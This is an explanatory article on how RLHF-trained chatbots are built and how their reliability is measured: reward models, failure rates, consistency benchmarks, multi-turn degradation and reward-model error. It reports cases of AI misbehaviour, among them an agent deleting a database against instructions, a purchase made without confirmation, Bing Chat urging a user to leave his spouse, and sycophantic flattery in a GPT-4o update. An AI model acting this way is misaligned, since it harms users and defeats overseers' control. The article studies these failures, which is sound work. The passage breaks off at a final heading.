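# How Reliably Feedback-Trained Chatbots Must Behave Before They Are Deployed

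## What is a feedback-trained chatbot, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Much of this further training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer more often. The resulting chatbots behave as their developers intend in most conversations and badly in a few. For example, a chatbot may invent a legal citation or delete a file that the user told it to leave alone. Before release, a developer has to judge whether such failures are rare enough, which depends on how much harm a single failure does. To make that judgement, the developer needs some idea of how the training works and a way to count failures.

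### The RLHF procedure

The network first learns to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and often fails to answer questions usefully. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and some facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his presidency, and stopped.

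The standard procedure for that further training dates from InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI built on its base model GPT-3. OpenAI then trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps.

The researchers first had a team of about 40 contractors write example answers to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts.

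Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt with an answer and returns a single score, r. The training assumes what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores.

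P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. This loss is about 0.05 when the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability of 95% and about 3 when it gave that choice 5%, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

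A reward model is an estimate of noisy human judgements. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the new group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, nearly as well as another rater would. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) describes ten reward models that he and a student trained independently on one standard dataset. The models gave clearly different scores to the same harmless question and answer about Superman. Some of this disagreement may do no damage, since the scores have no fixed zero, but it matters when it changes which of two answers scores higher.

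The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model receives a prompt at random from a further set, about 31,000 in the case of InstructGPT, and produces an answer. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person rates these answers. Formally, training searches for the model π that maximises

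E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the model produces to them. The penalty, KL, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model that came out of the imitation step. It is zero when the two agree exactly. The penalty is there because maximising the reward alone tends to make answers worse, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out. The developer sets β: a large value holds the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it go further in pursuit of reward.

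### An average over prompts

The E in this formula takes an average, which matters greatly for reliability. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 draws an answer ten points worse than usual. The average falls by 0.001 points, and a gain of about 0.001 points on each of the other prompts makes up for it. The formula therefore sets no minimum score for any single answer. It measures average-case behaviour, meaning behaviour averaged over the inputs that occur. Worst-case behaviour, on the worst input that could occur, improves only as far as the training happens to carry over to that input.

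The InstructGPT results also show large improvements on average. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Neither figure puts a limit on how bad the remaining answers are.

Some researchers have tried to build a limit on harm into the training objective. Safe RLHF, one such variant, trains a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness and requires the average cost to stay at or below zero. Chittepu and colleagues object that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets this requirement, and they add a test on held-out data. Their procedure returns the model only if a statistical upper bound on its cost is within the limit, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". The user chooses the acceptable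 risk of wrongly passing a model. The guarantee covers only the average cost over a distribution of prompts, as a learned cost model estimates it, so a model could pass and still give dangerous answers to a few prompts.

### What developers have added since

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert divides the training that follows text prediction into imitation of example answers, preference training (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last kind, a program scores the output, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. The Tülu 3 recipe, published in full in 2024, used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. DeepSeek relied far more on automatic checks for its reasoning model R1, which went through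 a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and a later stage that mixed in preference-based reward models. In 2026, several developers train specialist models for separate fields and then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Kimi K3 was trained from nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten.

Other models now do much of the writing and rating that people once did. The example answers for Tülu 3 came mainly from models such as GPT-4o. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against a list of written principles. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture for ChatGPT, which first learns to imitate ideal answers by people or existing models and then undergoes reinforcement learning on several weighted signals, including whether an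 answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, OpenAI reports alignment changes at stages from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. "Feedback-trained" now covers this whole mixture of methods. The scores come from more sources than in 2022, but reinforcement learning still raises the model's expected score over a set of training tasks.

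Chatbots with access to tools can now also browse the web, run code, edit files or place orders. Developers call a system that uses such tools over many steps an agent. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists computer use and browsing first among the model's strengths. For testing, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an agent's work from its outcome. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A user who reads only the conversation can miss that the booking failed.

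### One prompt, many possible answers

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects the probabilities of later tokens, so one run can produce a careful answer and the next a reckless one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software takes the most likely one. Even then, results can differ between runs, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Tools also add variation, for example through timing.

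Each prompt or task therefore has its own probability of going wrong, and one attempt reveals little about it. An agent might succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Anthropic recommends deciding whether an agent must succeed on every attempt or only once in several. If each attempt independently has a 75% chance of success, an agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Over ten tries, at least one success is practically certain, but the chance of succeeding every time is below 6%.

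### Capability and reliability

Capability means that a model can do a task, and success in even one of many attempts is evidence of it. Behavioural reliability is how dependably a model acts as its developer intends across runs, wordings, users and situations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which capable systems behaved unreliably. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. Neither failure came from a lack of skill, since the assistant only had to leave the database alone and Operator only had to ask before buying.

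Rabanser and colleagues derive four components of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and limits on how severe those failures are. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability, so a very capable system can be less dependable than a weaker one that does a narrow range of work. Their measures leave out deliberate attacks and questions of values. Behavioural reliability is broader because it also covers cases where a model could do what its developer intends but does something else.

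The line between the two properties is not always sharp. A chatbot that lacks a fact has a gap in capability. If it confidently makes up an answer when its developer wants it to admit ignorance, that is also a behavioural failure, and giving it more knowledge would only make such situations less frequent.

### Counting failures

A failure rate is the probability that a model will show a defined kind of bad behaviour in a single use. The behaviour must be defined carefully. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the output. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected class. A failure rate for one population of users and prompts may also not hold for another.

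A failure rate means little unless its author says whether it is per answer, per conversation or per task. If a chatbot fails in 0.1% of its answers and the failures are independent, a conversation of 20 answers has about a 2% chance of containing at least one failure. A task of 200 steps, with the same failure rate per step, has about an 18% chance. Real failures may cluster, because one bad answer can lead to another. In the extreme case, where the answers in a conversation are either all bad or all good, only 0.1% of conversations would contain a failure. The failure rate for 20-answer conversations could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to about 2%, and only measuring whole conversations can narrow that range.

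Engineers often express high success rates in nines, where three nines means 99.9% and five nines means 99.999%. Here is how the scale applies to conversations.

| Nines | Conversations without failure | Failure rate | Expected failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 99% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Three | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Four | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Five | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
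| Six | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Expected failure counts are averages, so actual counts vary. A chatbot with six nines of reliability (99.9999%) fails on average once per million conversations, but if failures are independent, a given million conversations has about a 37% chance of containing none.

Two chatbots in the same row of the table can behave quite differently. Suppose the first fails once in a thousand runs on every prompt, while the second fails every time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. If all prompts are equally common, both have a failure rate of 0.1%. But on its worst prompt, the first chatbot still fails only 0.1% of the time, while the second always fails, so a user who sends the second chatbot that prompt gains nothing by asking again.

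The count also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Ten thousand clumsy summaries may do less damage than ten deleted databases. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. How many nines a use requires depends first on its stakes. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can't matter much, so developers can correct errors by retraining before they add up. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few failures can do serious or irreversible harm.

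## How consistently do chatbots behave across runs, wordings and long conversations?

Most benchmarks run each task once and report the share that a model gets right. A score of 90% on such a test doesn't show whether the model would fail the same tasks or different ones on a second run, or how it performs when a user words the request differently or spells it out over several messages. Researchers have begun to measure this directly by repeating tasks, rewording them and spreading them over whole conversations.

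### The chance of succeeding every time

A measure called pass^k gives the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If a model succeeds on task t with probability p_t, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average over tasks of (p_t)^k

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues add a measure called outcome consistency. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, and then average the results over tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

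Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of their attempts. The erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the steady one always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | nearly 1 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

These two agents are the extremes. An agent with an average accuracy of 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90.

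The steady agent is usually easier to deploy. A tester who runs each task once finds every task it fails on, and the developer can then fix the failures, pass those tasks to a person or leave them out of the product. The agent does the remaining tasks correctly every time. The erratic agent fails on about a tenth of the tasks in one round of testing and a different tenth in the next, so removing the failed tasks doesn't make it more reliable, and somebody has to check all of its work.

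The steady agent's advantage depends on recognising which new requests it will fail, and new requests may not resemble those in the test. The erratic agent is better when failed attempts do no damage and a check can catch each one. One retry then raises its success rate from 90% to 99%, while the steady agent stays at 90% because it fails the same tasks again.

### Twelve measures of reliability

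Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented their study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They measured their four components of reliability with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Component | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between runs on success or failure |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
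| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and success rate |
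| | Discrimination | Chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | One minus the average severity of violations, where there were any |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent works at a simulated airline service desk, where it can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. The 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

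Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data tools returned. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the runs for broken rules. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in the servers' arithmetic, which can change with server load.

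### What the Princeton group found

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make steady behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

Outcome consistency was low throughout. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, scores averaged over the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a task scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent would therefore score 0.87 if all five runs agreed on four-fifths of the tasks and one run differed from the other four on each of the rest. Scores from so few runs also tend to be somewhat too high. The erratic agent above,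 whose true value is 0.64, would score about 0.71 on average.

An agent can also score high on consistency by reliably failing. The agent with the lowest accuracy in the dashboard's main table, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. According to Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three most consistent agents on that benchmark solve only 20% to 35% of the tasks. The study also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs, but some of the pattern may come from small models failing the same hard tasks every time.

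The agents' methods varied from run to run, as did their results. They tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computing they used varied widely. An agent can therefore reach the right result through a sequence of actions that nobody has tested.

Rewording requests caused more trouble than broken tools. Most agents recovered well from timeouts and error messages, with scores close to 1, but prompt robustness on the dashboard ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. At 0.76, an agent loses about a quarter of its accuracy when someone phrases the same request differently. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. On τ-bench, few sequences of actions are possible, so a misreading can do less damage. Writing after the incident, Rabanser and colleagues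 suggest that paraphrase tests could have revealed in advance whether Replit's coding assistant would follow the instruction to leave the database alone.

Newer models, especially Claude models, are better at estimating how often they succeed, although most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, has improved less. It matters when a user has to decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the failures. The dashboard's discrimination scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has the lowest score.

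The newest models broke rules less often than earlier ones. On τ-bench, the rules required an agent to verify a customer's identity, make no unauthorised changes, get amounts right and resist pressure to make exceptions to company policy. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare.

Readers can also use the dashboard to compare a model with its successor. The figures below come from two Princeton University pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

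| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

GPT-5.5 solved far more tasks, handled every rewording and was better at judging its own work, but its outcome consistency rose by only 0.034. Its compliance was slightly lower, though the difference is too small to mean much on 26 tasks. Consistency also varies by benchmark. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. On GAIA, the Princeton group found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

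### How far these results reach

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. The researchers also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another scaffold could give different results. The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, a language model that makes mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026) warns that rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

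Rabanser and colleagues point out that a temperature of zero may make agents look steadier than they are in products that use a higher setting. They also corrected two problems after the first version of the study. Their original formula gave a zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, which made agents look less consistent than they were. GAIA agents could also find the answers in a file they could open or in online copies of the benchmark, and the researchers blocked access to both. The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no results for GPT-6 Astra.

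Ten of the twelve metrics concern how an agent completes its tasks and how well it judges its own work. Only compliance and harm severity directly measure bad behaviour, so low outcome consistency doesn't by itself mean that an agent often does something its developer would forbid.

### Requests spread over a conversation

People often leave out details at first and supply them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models cope with this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for six kinds of work, including writing Python functions and querying databases, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The split version first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the facts one message at a time. A model that answers before it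 is told about the melting will answer three hours instead of the correct five.

Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a single message listing all its pieces, and a conversation in which GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Models scored 95% as well on the list as on the original, so splitting the instructions lost little information. In conversation, their scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

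To explain the fall, Laban and colleagues compared each model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. They call the 90th-percentile score aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points. The models could still do most of the work on a good run, but their scores varied much more from run to run. The more capable models were also more reliable when the whole request came in one message, but in conversation all the models were about equally unreliable.

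The models tended to give a complete answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then stick to their mistakes. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the original instructions came in a single message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversation. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached when it had the whole request from the start. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

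Revealing one fact per message makes the test harder than many real conversations. But the simulated user always supplied every fact eventually and never strayed from the subject, so Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger. Developers have since replaced the tested models, and the size of the loss may differ in current ones.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute Laban and colleagues' explanation. They attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and they report a method that substantially reduces the loss across a range of models. The two groups partly agree, since Laban and colleagues also found that most of the aptitude survived. A wrong answer is just as bad for the user under either explanation, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the problem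 might be fixed without a more capable model.

Long conversations can also change how a chatbot behaves. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became hostile or professed attachment to users during long conversations, and in one case tried to persuade a man to leave his spouse. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. A failure rate measured in short test conversations can therefore underestimate the rate in long ones.

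### Random and systematic errors

The difference between the erratic and the steady agent also appears in research on how AI systems might cause serious harm. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal fails systematically. A system that sometimes does something senseless fails at random, much as in an industrial accident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study with several authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

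error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average behaviour and the correct answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a task that an agent passes with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of bias², (1 − p)², and variance, p(1 − p). The erratic agent has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 on every task, so 90% of its error comes from variance, while all of the steady agent's error comes from bias.

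Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk, generally sampling each question at least 30 times. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Hard questions draw longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had a clearly larger random share of errors, although their accuracy was about the same.

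Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, errors on easy questions became more systematic, while the share of errors that were random tended to rise on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

The random share of error can rise even as random error falls. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, total error drops by more than half, but the random share rises from 50% to 75%. The method also needs a known correct answer, which limits what researchers can learn from it about a model's goals. Hägele and colleagues predict that future failures will look more like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they are extrapolating from 2025 models on tasks with defined targets.

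The remedy depends partly on whether an error is random or systematic. Combining several answers reduced the random part of the error in these experiments, but it doesn't remove a systematic error, which appears in every answer. Combining answers also helps little after an agent has already acted, for example by deleting a file.

### Would enough accuracy make consistency irrelevant?

Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for story ideas wants different ones each time, while two customers with the same claim to a refund should get the same decision. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting the metrics to suit the use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without supervision.

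A more basic objection is that developers should concentrate on accuracy because reliability will follow from capability. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. The single-message results of Laban and colleagues offer some support for this view, since the most capable models in those tests were also the most reliable.

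In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks in every run, and a model that does well on a benchmark can do much worse when its tasks are paraphrased. The point about harder benchmarks is less persuasive for a company whose tasks stay the same, because a model's accuracy on them may eventually approach 100%.

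Even when a chatbot is highly accurate, consistency matters more the more often it attempts the same task. At 99% accuracy, the chance of eight successes in a row on a task is between 92% and 99%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks, so measuring consistency adds fairly little information. Over a thousand attempts at the same task, the range is much wider even at 99.9% accuracy. The chance that every attempt succeeds is 37% if each carries the same small risk of failure, but 99.9% if all the failures fall on one task in a thousand.

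## Why does feedback training leave some bad behaviour in place?

Feedback training reduces bad behaviour that comes up in training and receives a low score. Some bad behaviour survives because the situations that provoke it are rare. Other bad behaviour comes up often but survives because raters like it, and flattery is the best-documented example. More training examples can help with rare situations, but not with flattery as long as raters keep rewarding it.

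### Rare situations

RLHF maximises average reward, so a situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs in training. If a situation makes up only one prompt in 100,000, a random set of 31,000 prompts, about as many as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used, has a 73% chance of not including it. The model's behaviour in that situation then depends on what it has learned from other prompts.

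A model often learns enough from feedback to avoid related bad behaviour as well. Scott Alexander, writing about the newly released ChatGPT on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, pointed out that a model trained not to praise racism also becomes less likely to praise sexism. But he doubted that this would remove every failure. He cited Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. By Alexander's account, Redwood had to find and penalise 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, "but you might never get to zero".

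If each further halving of the failure rate also took 6,000 bad outputs, going from 1% to less than one in a million would take 14 halvings, or 84,000 bad outputs. That number is manageable, but finding the outputs is much harder. Someone reading outputs at random would have to read 600,000 to find the first 6,000 failures and almost 5 billion to find the last 6,000. People who deliberately search for failures can find them far faster, but they mostly find the kinds they think to look for.

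Alexander also expected that training against one fault would sometimes make another worse. Raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, but these aims can conflict. Penalising unhelpful answers may lead the model to invent more facts, and penalising invented facts may lead it to give more offensive answers.

Developers can now train on far more examples than in 2022, because other models and automatic checks do much of the work that raters once did. Alexander thought that chatbots might become about as secure as ordinary computer systems, which only a few experts and very persistent people can break. But he objected to relying on the same method for an AI where "even one failure would be disastrous". A falling failure rate answers that objection only if it falls far enough before anyone deploys the system.

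### Low average error and high regret

Rarity also affects the reward model, which has few examples of rare cases to learn from. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues examine whether a reward model that is accurate on average must lead to good behaviour once a chatbot has been optimised against it.

Let R be the true reward, which measures what people actually want, and let R̂ be the reward model's estimate of it. D is the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's training data. A policy is a rule for choosing answers, such as a trained chatbot. The analysis uses two quantities:

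error = average over D of |R̂ − R| / (highest R − lowest R)

regret = (best possible average reward − the policy's average reward) / (best possible − worst possible)

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one under the true reward, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues fix a maximum error ε and a maximum regret L. They call D safe if, for every reward model with an error of at most ε, a policy that maximises the model's score has regret below L, and unsafe otherwise.

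The smallest example has one prompt and two possible answers.

| | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer | 1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model scores the good answer correctly but scores the harmful one 1.1 too high. Its average error is only 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011, because the harmful answer makes up just 1% of the data. But a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the harmful answer every time, so its regret is 1. An average error below 0.01 would rule this out. If the harmful answer made up one in a million training examples, the average error would have to be below one in a million.

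RLHF's KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot close to its starting model, offers some protection. With the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of the harmful answer by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the harmful answer's lead in learned reward. Suppose the starting model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and β is 0.1. The gap of 0.1 in the table then raises that share to only 2.7%.

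A larger mistake overcomes the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the harmful answer once in a million times, the training data contain it equally rarely, and the reward model scores it at 3. The average error is only three millionths, yet the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for RLHF, in which the reward model learns from comparisons. Their result applies when every prompt has a bad answer that the starting model gives rarely enough. They expect real language models to meet this condition, since these models give almost every possible answer a tiny probability.

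The analysis also shows that a small enough error guarantees low regret if the training data give every possible answer some probability. But the error must be smaller when the rarest answer is less probable, and a chatbot has so many possible answers that the rarest has a very low probability.

Better data can't always solve the problem either. Suppose a reward model's maximum error is 1% and a chatbot could behave badly in 100 ways that have no answers in common. Their shares of the training data add up to at most 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less. The reward model can be wrong about that behaviour and stay within the 1% limit. One example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Raters will almost never have seen such an answer, and there are many other odd styles like it.

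These theorems show that a bad reward model can exist within the error limit, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and they describe their results as weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. The theorems also assume that the policy finds the answer with the highest score. In practice, reinforcement learning uses answers that the model happens to produce, which may never include a one-in-a-million answer. If a bad answer does become common during training, the developer can collect new comparisons that include it and correct the reward model. The theorems therefore don't predict that a given chatbot will fail, but they do mean that a developer can't infer safety from a reward model's low average error alone.

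### When raters reward the wrong thing

A chatbot can learn sycophancy even when the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or praise them when the facts or good judgement call for something else. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the flattering answer 0.41 points higher. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the flattering answer 98% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

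*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalises this mechanism and identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses that result and points out that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparisons. If raters in the example above chose the honest answer 60% of the time, the same training would produce a model that is honest 98% of the time.

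### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the button data had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus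 on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update.

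The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The new reward signal came from the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would also do well on the test. The testers' impressions were useful because they came from a different source.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after it began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people may have talked to the faulty version. Restoring the old model couldn't reverse any decisions they had made on the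 new one's advice.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some users try certain updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update quickly partly because the fault was so common. Staff would probably have needed much longer to notice a fault that affected one conversation in 100,000.

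### How often chatbots side with the user

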